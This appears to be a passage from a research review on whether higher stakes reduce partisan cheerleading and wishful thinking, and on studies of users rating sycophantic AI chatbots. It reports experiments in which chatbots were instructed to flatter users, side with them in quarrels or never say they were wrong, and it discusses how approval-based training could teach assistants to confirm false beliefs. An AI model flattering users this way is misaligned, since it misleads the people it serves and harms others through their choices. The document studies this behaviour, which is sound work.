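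Across both years, unpaid partisans gave answers that wrongly favoured their party 39.6% of the time and answers that wrongly hurt it 28.1% of the time, a bias of 11.5 points. Payment reduced the bias to 6.1 points.

In 2008 Prior and colleagues told another group, without offering payment, that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as possible. The bias was 9.9 points in the control group, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with this appeal.

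The private cost of error doesn't easily explain this, because the appeal didn't raise that cost. Prior and colleagues suggest that many partisans treat factual questions as opinion questions unless someone gives them a reason to do otherwise. On this view, money works partly by showing people that a question is factual. But Bullock and Lenz note that brief requests for accuracy had no clear effect in Bullock's research or in two studies by the political scientist Adam Berinsky.

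Bullock and Lenz also describe an experiment by Robbett and Matthews that varied the consequences of error in a way closer to Caplan's example of voting. Groups voted on the answers to factual questions, and everyone in a group earned money if its answer was correct. People answered in a less partisan way when their own vote decided the group's answer than when it did not, and the effect was about as large as the effect of payments in other studies. Because everyone had the same reason to want the group to be right, this is some of the best evidence that people are more partisan when their own errors have no consequences.

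### Where payments change little

Most of these questions were about economic statistics and other figures that few people know from memory. Payments have less effect on answers about subjects that the parties are actively fighting over.

Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, asked people about claims such as whether millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. Dolan (2020) reports in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading* that there were 2,700 participants. Before judging each claim, participants chose one of five news articles to read: one each from a left-leaning source, a right-leaning source and a source with special expertise, and two from mainstream outlets. Some participants could earn money for correct answers.

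Peterson and Iyengar concluded that cheerleading enlarges the divide over facts "only modestly". Payment had no effect on which articles people chose, and participants who could earn money still went to their own side's outlets. The researchers found the same preferences in the web browsing of 855 people who agreed to be tracked.

Peterson and Iyengar repeated the design during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment* (2022) reports their July 2020 survey of 1,700 Americans, 1,447 of whom supported or leaned towards a party. Republicans were 34 percentage points more likely than Democrats to choose a right-leaning source about the virus, and payment again made no real difference to which news people chose. On factual questions about the virus, paying 25 cents raised the share of correct answers by 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, and paying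 $1 raised it by 3 points. On other disputed subjects, including immigrant crime and climate change, the two payments raised the share by 5 and 4 points respectively.

The reading stage may explain some of the contrast with earlier experiments. An article from a partisan outlet could give someone who knew nothing a reason to believe her party's answer, and these articles sometimes left out the fact needed to answer the question. The survey also had no "don't know" option. But the participants were generally confident in their answers, unlike the people in 2012 who admitted ignorance when paid to. They seem to have chosen news that suited their politics because they expected it to be right, so a payment for accuracy gave them no reason to look elsewhere.

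The pandemic also offers a rough test of whether people put partisanship aside when their health is at risk. The average partisan gap on the COVID-19 questions was 29 percentage points, only slightly smaller than the 32 points on other subjects. Peterson and Iyengar take this to mean that the danger did not make people less partisan. But knowing the answers to most of these questions would not have helped anyone avoid the virus. They asked, for example, whether official figures exaggerated the number of deaths, whether the virus came from a Chinese laboratory, and how American deaths compared with those in Western Europe.

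Two questions had more practical value. The parties agreed on whether older people made up a disproportionate share of the deaths, and 81% of partisans were right. Democrats were much more likely to be right about whether scientists generally agreed that the drug hydroxychloroquine could treat the disease, even though a patient might have acted on the answer. Two questions are too few to settle the matter, and their results conflict.

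Peterson told Dolan that the divisions might shrink more on topics where being wrong has serious consequences. Even $1 is very little compared with the $35 Ruth could lose on her bank transfer, let alone the harm from a wrong medical decision.

### What the payments uncover

Researchers disagree about why payments change people's answers. Colin may know that crime fell but admit it only when a correct answer earns him money, as in Bullock and colleagues' model. Or he may have had no view until someone asked him. Without payment, he remembers a few alarming news stories, stops there and says that crime rose. If a correct answer pays, he keeps thinking, remembers a report that crime was falling, and changes his answer. Bullock and Lenz call the lazier version of this process congenial inference.

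The disagreement matters for the claim that people give up false beliefs when being wrong has consequences for them. If paid respondents merely stop cheering for their side, their beliefs haven't changed, and the experiments show only a change in what people say. If payment makes them think harder, it has changed their beliefs, as Caplan's idea of rationality on standby would predict.

Bullock and Lenz add that respondents may give answers that favor their party while honestly trying to be right. A Republican who remembers nothing about inflation in the 1980s except that Reagan was a Republican may guess that it fell, because he thinks Republicans generally govern well. Payment might still change his answer by making him doubt that rule of thumb.

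Paid respondents might also be guessing what the researcher counts as correct. A Republican who assumes professors are left-wing could collect the money by giving a left-wing answer he doesn't believe. If many people did this, payments would move answers most when the truth favoured the Democrats. Bullock and Lenz checked seven questions whose answers clearly favoured one party. Payments narrowed the gap by 7 percentage points when the truth favoured Democrats and by 12 when it favoured Republicans. This counts against the idea that respondents were guessing what the researcher wanted, although seven questions are few.

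If respondents are hiding the truth, paying them should produce more correct answers as well as less partisan ones. Prior and colleagues found a clear rise in correct answers in 2004 but not in 2008. The appeal in 2008 left the share of correct answers almost unchanged, at 33.5% against 33.2% in the control group. Errors that favoured the respondent's party fell from 38.3% to 34.9%, while errors that hurt it rose from 28.4% to 31.6%. These respondents probably stopped guessing in their party's favour and guessed in some other way, since revealing facts they had kept to themselves would have raised the share of correct answers.

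Yet Prior and colleagues also found that money and appeals had no effect on people who knew little about politics and the largest effect on people who knew a lot. In the control group, the better-informed partisans were more biased, as one would expect if they knew the facts and withheld them. Both processes probably occur, but these experiments can't determine in what proportions.

People can learn from evidence when they are paid for accuracy, whatever they believed at the start. In *Learning Together Slowly*, Hill (2017) gave people a series of computer-generated hints about whether a political statement was true, and told them that the hints were right three times out of four. His payment scheme rewarded them for reporting exactly how likely they thought the statement was. Someone who starts at 50% and gets one hint that the statement is true should move to 75%. Hill's participants moved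 about 73% as far as they should have, measured in log odds, which would take this person to roughly 69%. They gave less weight to hints that contradicted their initial view, but Democrats and Republicans still converged on the truth. Since Hill paid for accuracy throughout, his results can't show how the same people would have treated the hints without payment.

### Tests that do not pay for accuracy

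A better way to detect cheerleading is to ask a question that nobody could honestly get wrong. Early in 2017, Donald Trump's supporters were disputing reports that his inauguration had drawn a smaller crowd than Obama's. In *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, Schaffner and Luks (2018) showed people an unlabeled photograph of each crowd and asked which had more people. Obama's crowd was obviously far larger, but Bullock and Lenz report that 15% of Trump voters picked the wrong photograph, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton voters.

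Such a question requires little memory or reasoning, because the answer is in front of the respondent. In Good Authority's *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, Schaffner and Luks argue that a wrong answer could really only come from people knowingly supporting their side. The share who answered wrongly might have been higher if more Trump voters had recognised the photographs. Ross and Levy repeated the study in a 2023 paper and found a smaller effect. PsyPost's *Expressive responding* reports that they too concluded that some Republicans were answering expressively. Still, about 85% of Trump voters in the original study did not choose the wrong picture, even though the right answer embarrassed their candidate and a wrong one carried no penalty.

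Bullock and Lenz also describe an experiment by Huber and Yair, who reasoned that people cheer to send a message. If so, people who have already sent it should have less need to send it through their answers. Huber and Yair asked partisans to judge how attractive political candidates were, and let some of them express their partisan feelings first. Those who did so gave less partisan judgments.

Other studies have found very little cheering. Berinsky's experiments, which Bullock and Lenz review, examined the false rumour that Obama is a Muslim. When asked directly, 44% of Republicans said he was. Berinsky offered to let some people finish the survey five minutes early if they said he was not. Of the Republicans who got this offer, 42% still said he was a Muslim. On one estimate of how people value their time, the five minutes were worth about $3, more than any of the payments for a single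 answer in the experiments above.

Berinsky also used a method that hides each person's answer to an embarrassing question. People in one group see a list of statements and say only how many they believe. People in another group do the same with a list that includes one more statement, here that Obama is a Muslim. The difference between the two groups' average numbers estimates the share who believe the extra statement. For Republicans it was 37%, which suggests that about 7 percentage points of the original 44% were cheering. Bullock and Lenz warn that anonymity gives people only a weak reason to be sincere, so the true amount of cheering could be higher.

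The claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election appears to be sincere for many of those who make it. Graham and Yair (2023) found that people who were confident of it remained so over time, which is unusual for political falsehoods and did not happen with Trump's earlier claim that millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. They also found that some people suspected the 2020 claim was probably true without fully accepting it. They conclude that expressive responding is strong on some questions and absent on others. Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, describe the debate over expressive responding as ongoing and add that researchers have seldom asked whether the meaning of such answers changes over time.

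People's actions are further evidence of what they believe. Bullock and Lenz cite research showing that Republicans were less likely to enrol in health insurance under Obama's Affordable Care Act, and that parents seemed to vaccinate their children more when their own party held the presidency. Fund managers put more money into companies run by people of their own party, although this lowered their returns. More experienced managers did this less. But an early finding that partisans spend more after their side wins an election depended mainly on unusual figures from one state in one year.

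These examples count against a simple version of the idea that people give up partisan beliefs once error has harmful consequences. A child who misses a vaccination is at real risk. But the parents may not expect any harm, and a fund manager's clients bear much of the loss from bad investments.

### When someone who is cheering talks to an assistant

If Colin knows that crime fell but tells his assistant that it rose, he isn't misled when the assistant agrees. He may still enjoy the answer and give it a thumbs-up. An assistant that learns from his rating may then harm someone else by giving the same answer to a student who has no view about crime and believes what she reads.

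If Colin knows that he has no idea whether crime rose, the assistant's agreement affects him more. Before it agreed, he was only repeating his side's line, but now he has what looks like an independent reason to believe it. Responses to the 2012 "don't know" payments suggest that many people are aware of their own ignorance of political facts.

If Colin sincerely believes that crime rose, he resembles the people who chose their own side's news even when they were paid to be accurate. Like them, he would probably choose an assistant that agreed with him because he would think it was more accurate.

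Survey respondents also differ from users in that they didn't ask the question. Someone who asks an assistant about crime often wants to know the answer, so he may behave more like the people who saw Prior and colleagues' appeal for accuracy than like the control group. But a user who types "crime went up under him, didn't it?" could be curious or venting, and the assistant can't easily tell which. Huber and Yair's result hints that a user who is venting might take a correction better after he has had his say, though their experiment involved no assistant and no correction.

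These researchers also didn't ask people whether they liked being told they were wrong. A respondent who drops his party's answer for 17 cents has shown that he doesn't need to say it. But he may still rate an assistant poorly for correcting him, because he loses nothing by doing so.

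## Laboratory tests of whether higher stakes reduce wishful thinking

Political questions are an awkward test of Caplan's theory because people may answer them to show loyalty. Economists can avoid this problem in the laboratory by making one answer good news for a participant, paying her for accuracy whichever answer is right, and varying the payment. Wishful thinking is the tendency to believe something more readily because it would be good for you. If people weigh accuracy against comfort, they should engage in less wishful thinking when they are paid more for accuracy.

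### Mistakes that nobody wants to make

People can keep making some errors even when offered a large payment for a correct answer, for reasons unrelated to comfort. Suppose that 1% of 40-year-old women have breast cancer, and that a scan gives a positive result for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. How likely is a woman with a positive scan to have cancer? Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of those get a positive result, but so do about 95 healthy women. The answer is 8 in 103, or about 7.8%. Most people give a much higher figure, though they don't want the woman to be ill. They don't know how to do the calculation, or don't realize that they need to.

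In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave this problem and several others to 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some students could earn a bonus of $1.30 for a correct answer and others $130, more than the typical student's monthly income. Students offered the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on the questions but did clearly better on only one of the six types of task, a set of trick questions where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, such as one about the price of a bat and a ball. Even with the larger bonus, students got between 40% and 90% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The 68 economists and students of experimental economics whom the researchers had asked to forecast the results expected, on average, that the larger bonus would improve performance by a quarter.

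People may try harder when they are paid to be accurate, but they will still make mistakes if they don't know how to work out the answer. By contrast, on Caplan's account, someone with a comforting false belief could work out the truth but prefers not to, so a large enough payment should change her mind. The Nairobi results therefore don't count against Caplan, but they show that an error persisting despite payment may be an ordinary mistake rather than a motivated one.

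### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful Thinking*, showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. He made some students "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, and the others "bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Both groups saw the same charts and could earn a bonus for accuracy of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session. On average, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did.

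Mayraz used the bonus to compare two theories. One was Brunnermeier and Parker's optimal expectations, in which people balance the pleasure of hope against the cost of bad decisions. The other was his own, in which desire distorts belief directly, whatever the consequences. Applied to this experiment, the theories give these formulas for how far a person's prediction departs from an unbiased one:

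Optimal expectations: bias = [η/(1 − η)] × κσ²/α

Mayraz's theory: bias = ψ × κσ²

Here κ is how much she gains when the price moves in her favour, σ² is her uncertainty about the price, and α is the size of the accuracy bonus. Her character traits are η, the weight she gives to looking forward to things, and ψ, how optimistic she is. Only the optimal expectations model includes the bonus, and it implies that a bonus five times as large cuts the bias to a fifth.

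The gap between farmers and bakers was £298 with the £1 bonus, £569 with the £2 bonus and £645 with the £5 bonus. The increase could be due to chance, but Mayraz could statistically reject the fall from £298 to about £60 that optimal expectations implied. The £5 analysis included only 39 people, so he could have missed a modest fall. Uncertainty had a clearer effect. The gap was £635 on the charts that students found hardest to predict and £269 on the others, which is consistent with both theories.

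The least confident students showed a gap of £276, against £628 for the more confident ones. This is evidence against the idea that students who thought the task hopeless just wrote down a price they liked, since the least confident should then have shown the most bias. A bigger concern is that the basic result may be unreliable. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports that Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez tried to replicate it in 2022 and found apparent pessimism instead.

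Coutts (2019), in *Testing models of belief bias*, compared optimal expectations with a theory by Bracha and Brown, in which distorting reality is itself a psychological strain, even if it leads to no bad decisions. People judged how likely various events were when money depended on the outcome, and Coutts varied both the prizes and the payments for accuracy. Engelmann and colleagues report that he found wishful thinking in only one of three tasks and that higher payments did not reduce it. Barron's *Belief updating* (2021) found no tendency to give good news more weight than bad news in purely financial questions. So the prospect of winning money doesn't reliably produce wishful thinking in the first place.

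### Shocks and losses

Engelmann and colleagues suspected that fear would have a stronger effect than hope. In their first experiment, people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for about a seventh of a second and said whether it leaned left or right. If it leaned in one of those directions, they had a one in three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers couldn't prevent the shock. Someone who persuaded herself that the pattern leaned the safe way felt calmer for a few seconds, but risked missing the bonus for a correct answer.

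The researchers measured wishful thinking by subtracting people's accuracy on threatening patterns from their accuracy on safe ones. They ran three further experiments online, in which people risked losing money instead of getting a shock.

| Task | Threat | People | Bonus for a correct answer | Wishful thinking (percentage points) | Effect of the higher bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one brief pattern | Electric shock | 60 | €1 or €20 | 4 | No clear change |
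| Judge one brief pattern | Losing 10p or £5 | 221 | 10p or £8 | 17 | No clear change |
| Judge a series of eight patterns | Losing £1 | 426 | 5p or £10 | 4 | No clear change |
| Say whether most of 100 dots are red or blue | Losing £1 | 407 | 5p or £10 | 8 | Fell among some people who counted |

Across four experiments, people correctly identified 78% of safe patterns but only 70% of threatening ones. In the second experiment, wishful thinking was 16.6 points with a 10p bonus and 17.0 with an £8 bonus. When the possible loss was made 50 times larger, people said they felt more anxious, but wishful thinking rose by only about 3 points, which could have been chance.

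These answers seem to reflect what people believed they had seen. In the shock experiment, the researchers also asked people how confident they were, using a payment scheme that rewarded honest reports, and the results were similar. In the political surveys, by contrast, a payment of about 17 cents removed more than half of the partisan gap. If sincere wishful thinking persists despite a bonus of £8, much of the partisan gap that 17 cents removed probably never reflected sincere belief.

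### When paying for accuracy helps

Unlike in the other tasks, people could improve their answers in the dot task by working harder. They had up to 40 seconds to look, which was long enough to count the dots. The higher bonus made people slightly more accurate overall and reduced wishful thinking among the 38% who said they sometimes counted. The 9% who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little wishful thinking with either bonus.

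Engelmann and colleagues conclude that wishful thinking resembles an automatic process. It shifts people's beliefs towards the comforting answer as far as the evidence allows, and people don't weigh that comfort against what they could lose by being wrong. Paying them for accuracy can reduce wishful thinking indirectly, by getting them to collect better evidence.

Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, studied beliefs that people want to hold because they are flattering. Positive feedback changed people's beliefs lastingly, while the effect of negative feedback faded. People also recalled the two kinds of feedback differently. Here, paying people for accurate beliefs did reduce the bias. One possible reason is that people can search their memories harder when they are paid for accuracy, but can't look again at a pattern that has vanished.

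None of these experiments clearly shows that paying people for accuracy eliminates the bias. The people who always counted dots come closest to showing this, but they chose to count, so they may have been less prone to wishful thinking from the start. The bias shrank in Zimmermann's study and among the occasional counters, and the partisan gap shrank in most of the political surveys. Payment did not reduce the bias in Mayraz's experiment, in the one task where Coutts found a bias, or in Engelmann and colleagues' first three experiments.

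### What a bias that ignores stakes would do to the prediction

If people hold most comforting beliefs regardless of the stakes, the first step of the prediction is wrong. Ruth would be as inclined to believe that her bank charges nothing when $35 is at stake as when 35 cents is. Like Colin, she would find the confirming response more convincing and approve of it. An assistant trained on such approval would learn to confirm false beliefs about money and health as well as politics.

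Users might even want confirmation more when a mistake would harm them. In a fifth experiment with 600 people, Engelmann and colleagues kept the possible earnings the same but described them to one group as losses from a starting sum and to the other as gains. The loss group showed about 14 points of wishful thinking, while the gain group leaned about 5 points towards pessimism. Subjects where a mistake could ruin someone are often frightening, and a worrying lump is more like the threat of a shock than Colin's opinion about crime is.

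But people in these experiments, like the homeowner who can't easily sell, could do nothing about the shock or the loss. If the $35 makes Ruth open the bank's price list, she will have clear evidence and little room for wishful thinking. Higher stakes would then reduce her bias the way the bonus did for the people who counted dots.

Seeking more information corrects wishful thinking only where the evidence gives a clear answer. Mayraz notes that people facing important decisions have good reason to seek information, but that even informed experts often disagree in fields such as finance and politics. A patient can read about lumps all evening and still not know whether hers is harmless. If this is right, users would prefer confirmation wherever the evidence doesn't rule out what they hope is true, including on some subjects where error could kill them. So if a study found that users welcomed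 correction about bank fees more than about crime, the reason might be that the evidence about fees is clearer, rather than that mistakes about fees cost them money.

### Whether the payments were large enough, and whether people noticed them

Defenders of the trade-off can reply that the payments were too small. Mayraz calls the sums in his own experiment relatively trivial. Engelmann and colleagues paid the £8 bonus for only one randomly chosen answer among those eligible. Someone who finished the experiment gave about 48 eligible answers, so each was worth about 17p. The researchers estimate that wishful thinking about threatening patterns cost a person up to 87p on average, or roughly ten minutes' pay. A nervous participant might accept that loss to feel calmer.

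The earlier worked example shows how an experiment with small payments could miss a trade-off. If the comfort value v is £5, a person whose bias is v/(2s), up to a maximum of 1, chooses the maximum whether the private cost s is 1p or 87p. She reduces her bias only when s exceeds £2.50, so the experiment would find no response even though she would respond to a larger payment.

This reply gives up part of Caplan's theory, because his typical person abandons a bias when keeping it costs almost any amount of money. The size of the increases is also evidence against it. People differ in how much they value comfort, so when a bonus rises 80-fold or 200-fold, at least some of them should start to value the money more than the comfort. Engelmann and colleagues cite a study by Simmons and Massey in which even larger payments, of up to $50, did not correct football fans' excessive optimism about their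 team. That is more than Ruth stands to lose. Enke and colleagues offered far more, but they were not testing beliefs that people wanted to hold.

The evidence is against another reply, that people didn't notice the payment. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, people took longer to answer when the bonus was higher and said that they concentrated more. Before the third and fourth experiments, the researchers also told people that those who focused on the high-prize questions earned more on average. In Nairobi, two-thirds of the students later recalled the exact size of their bonus.

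However, people could notice the bonus without noticing their own bias. Someone who is sure she saw the safe pattern expects to win the £8, so she doesn't realise she is giving up a chance of it for comfort. The researchers didn't tell people after each answer whether it was right, so they had little chance to find out. Perhaps they would have given up the comforting answer if they had known it was losing them money. Ruth is in the same position when she rates the answer about her bank.

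## When users approve of an assistant that confirms their views

Colin may enjoy his belief about crime and still not want an assistant to confirm it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than anything else they wanted from AI. But developers train assistants on how people react to particular answers, and those reactions may not match what people say in surveys.

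Several teams have measured how people rate assistants that agree with them. None varied the consequences of a mistake for participants while keeping the task the same. But those consequences differed between the teams' tasks, so the results give a first indication of whether people approve of confirmation mainly when a mistake would have few consequences for them.

### Discussing policy with a chatbot

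Naveed and Fain set up four versions of the same language model, GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline received no special instructions. They instructed an "objective" version to judge users' claims on their merits and to change its mind only for a good reason, a "soft-sycophantic" version to lead with agreement and raise any concerns gently, and a "hard-sycophantic" version never to tell users that they were wrong.

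The instructions had large effects. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. By the end, the objective version answered 82% of questions correctly, the baseline 60%, the soft-sycophantic version 45% and the hard-sycophantic version 9%. All four did about equally well on general knowledge questions when nobody pressed them.

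Two hundred Americans then each talked to one of the versions about three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated the chatbot on five-point scales. The objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. It also scored about half a point lower than both sycophantic versions for satisfaction. But the sycophantic versions did no better than the baseline on any of these measures.

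These people would have lost nothing by being wrong, because they received $6.67 whatever they said and were told in the instructions that there were no right or wrong opinions. Whether governments should ban plastics depends largely on values, so an assistant that agreed with someone about it wasn't necessarily confirming a false belief. The ratings therefore show how people react when an assistant challenges their opinions, and they might react differently when it corrects a factual error.

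The participants may also have disliked the objective version's tone. Naveed and Fain told it to push back directly, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of agreement and tone.

In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions of the chatbot to improve two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. If the emails had been real, a chatbot that praised a weak draft could have lost them a refund or left the noise unresolved. But both situations were invented, and the pay was again flat. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, and Naveed and Fain found no clear difference in final quality between the versions. They report ratings of the chatbot only for the policy discussions, so it is unclear whether people minded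 criticism less when they were trying to write a good email.

### Advice about quarrels

People more clearly prefer confirmation when the question is whether they behaved badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined they had written one of four posts to a Reddit forum where readers judge personal disputes. The readers had judged all four posters to be in the wrong. Participants then read a reply that either endorsed or condemned the poster's actions.

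In the third experiment, 800 people each talked with a chatbot for eight rounds about a real quarrel from their past. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on seven-point scales, when the AI took their side.

| Measure | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own past quarrel (800 people) |
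|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the AI more when it took their side. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those whose AI had condemned their behaviour apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose AI had endorsed it.

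Tone doesn't seem to explain these results. In the first experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a warm, human style and a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no clear difference to how people rated the reply's quality or whether they would use the AI again. This makes it less likely that Naveed and Fain's participants objected only to the objective version's tone. However, a warm reply that tells users they behaved badly may still be tactless.

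Participants lost nothing if they reached the wrong verdict in the imagined disputes. In the third experiment, a participant could in principle have damaged a real relationship by refusing to apologise, but the quarrel was in the past and usually minor. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they looked for "relatively low-stakes" conflicts so as not to distress people. Yet in their discussion they call interpersonal conflict a "high-stakes" concern. The two descriptions may refer to different people's stakes. Someone who never apologises for small slights may lose little herself, but the friends she slights go without an apology and society becomes slightly less pleasant.

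The preference for the supportive AI was smaller when people discussed their own quarrels. Having a real relationship at stake may have made them value an honest opinion more. But the margins of error overlap, and the experiments also differed in other ways. One group read a single prepared reply, while the other had a whole conversation and could argue back.

Many participants didn't realise that the sycophantic chatbot was merely siding with them, and they often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Like Ruth when she is sure that her bank charges nothing, they may have approved of the response because they believed it was accurate.

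Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that endorsed people's behaviour with one that condemned it. The study had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. So the experiments show that people would rather hear that they were right than that they were wrong, but not that people want an assistant to be more sycophantic than it already is.

### Political conversations and the market for news

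Rathje and colleagues studied conversations about four highly polarised political issues. According to Naveed and Fain, people became more extreme and more certain after talking to a sycophantic chatbot, and they preferred sycophantic responses. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, add that ordinary models had no effect on people's attitudes, while models instructed to be sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did. Like Colin, the participants had almost nothing to lose by being mistaken. But political attitudes, like opinions about plastics, are partly a matter of values, so people who prefer agreement about them don't necessarily prefer falsehood.

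News companies have long served customers who want both accuracy and agreement. The economists Felix Chopra, Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth gave Americans different impressions of whether a news outlet was biased to the left, biased to the right or unbiased, then measured demand for a newsletter based on its articles. Learning of a bias reduced people's demand much more when it ran against their politics than when it matched them. The economists estimate that the desires for accuracy and confirmation are about equally important. These desires can be hard to tell apart. Peterson and Iyengar's participants, for example, seem to choose their own side's news because they believe it is more accurate.

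### Decisions with money attached

Conlon and Schwardmann studied something closer to Ruth's situation. They gave each of 1,510 people ten decisions from a set of thirty, including how to divide savings between a bank account and shares, how much tax someone owed and how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Each person first said which way she was leaning. She then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one with an extra instruction to help her feel confident in her leaning.

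The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%. The researchers never told participants about the instruction.

People liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision, though this difference could have been due to chance. People had some reason to answer the question about a later decision honestly, because the researchers acted on the answers of a randomly chosen 1% of participants.

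These differences are very small, and Conlon and Schwardmann could detect them only because they compared about 10,000 conversations. Using a better model made a larger difference. People rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 higher than its older GPT-4o, by 0.18 points for usefulness and 0.12 points for enjoyment.

The more sycophantic chatbot was probably also less informative. The ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and made answers to factual problems more accurate. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected it to push people further towards their initial leanings. The more sycophantic version hardly brought choices together at all. On decisions without a correct answer, it made people more certain than the ordinary chatbot did that they had chosen well, but they still rated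 it lower overall.

An error could cost these participants money, because twenty-four of the thirty decisions had payments attached. In one, people earned $3 if they estimated a probability to within five percentage points of the right answer. But only seven of the thirty decisions had an objectively correct answer. Someone who regrets how much she gave to a stranger hasn't made a factual error like Ruth's about her bank's fee.

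The other six decisions were hypothetical or carried no payment for accuracy. They included forecasting the stock market, naming a price for two bags of coffee and judging a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. If people indulge false beliefs when errors cost them nothing, the extra sycophancy should have had a more positive effect on ratings for these six decisions than for the other twenty-four. Conlon and Schwardmann report its effect on ratings only for all thirty decisions together. They compare kinds of decision, such as moral and non-moral ones, only to see how the chatbots changed people's choices. Comparing ratings on paid and unpaid decisions would be informative but not conclusive, because the coffee question differs from the probability question in more than payment.

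Participants also said whether they would rather discuss the current decision with a chatbot or save the conversation for a later decision. They were more eager to discuss complex problems and problems with a correct answer, and less eager to discuss moral ones. If people outside the laboratory do the same, much of their feedback will be about questions they want to get right.

### Wrong advice and a ten-cent penalty

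In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied the cost of an error while keeping the questions the same. They asked people about small details in six films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong and let participants decline to answer any of them.

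In three of the five experiments, a randomly chosen half of the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table gives the results for people who had access to the AI's advice. The first figure in each pair is for those with no money at stake, and the second is for those with money at stake.

| Participants in the experiment | How the advice appeared | Requests for advice, out of six | Correct answers | Questions declined |
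|---|---|---|---|---|
| 812 | On request | 5.44 → 4.93 | 10% → 17% | 1% → 2% |
| 843 | On request | 5.27 → 4.53 | 11% → 16% | 2% → 8% |
| 853 | Automatically | – | 7% → 14% | 1% → 7% |

With money at stake, people asked for advice less often and answered more accurately. In the last experiment they couldn't avoid seeing the advice, so those who improved must have rejected it more often. In the last two experiments, money made no difference to the accuracy of people without access to the AI. This suggests that money mainly made people more sceptical of the AI, and Ruth would need that scepticism to benefit from having $35 at stake.

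Most people nevertheless kept following bad advice. In the last experiment, people who saw the advice and had money at stake got 14% of the questions right and 79% wrong, and declined the other 7%. At 10 cents a question, they lost about 39 cents each on average, while people who had money at stake but saw no advice lost about 4 cents. Many of those who followed the advice probably didn't realize it was hurting them. In the first of the three experiments, people with money at stake rated their confidence at 74 out of 100 if they could consult the AI and 38 if they couldn't.

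Marcoccia and colleagues found that a small private cost makes people rely on an AI somewhat less. Their experiments can't show whether it also makes people less fond of hearing what they want to hear, because participants didn't rate the AI and the AI wasn't sycophantic. It gave everyone the same kind of wrong answer, and nobody had a reason to hope that the turtle was green.

### Why the studies are hard to compare

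| Study | What an error could cost the participant | What the researchers compared | Which version people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naveed and Fain, policy discussions | Nothing | Objective, ordinary and sycophantic chatbots | Ordinary and sycophantic over objective |
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined disputes | Nothing | Endorsement and condemnation | Endorsement |
| Cheng and colleagues, own quarrels | Possibly some harm to a relationship | Endorsement and condemnation | Endorsement, by a smaller margin |
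| Conlon and Schwardmann, thirty decisions | Up to a few dollars on most decisions | Ordinary and more sycophantic chatbots | Ordinary, by a very small margin |

People preferred agreement when they had little or nothing to lose from a mistake, and rejected extra agreement when they had money at stake. This appears to fit the predicted pattern, but the difference in stakes may not explain it. The studies with little at stake mostly tested whether people dislike an assistant that challenges them, while the study with money tested whether they want one that agrees even more than usual. People could easily dislike being challenged without wanting extra agreement, whatever the stakes.

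Naveed and Fain also tested both an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one, so their data allow a fairer comparison. Users rated the hard-sycophantic version about 0.12 points lower than the ordinary one for satisfaction and 0.03 points higher for respect, and both differences could easily be due to chance. So people chatting about policy for a flat fee showed no stronger preference for extra sycophancy than people making paid decisions did. But each version had only about 50 users, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest preference.

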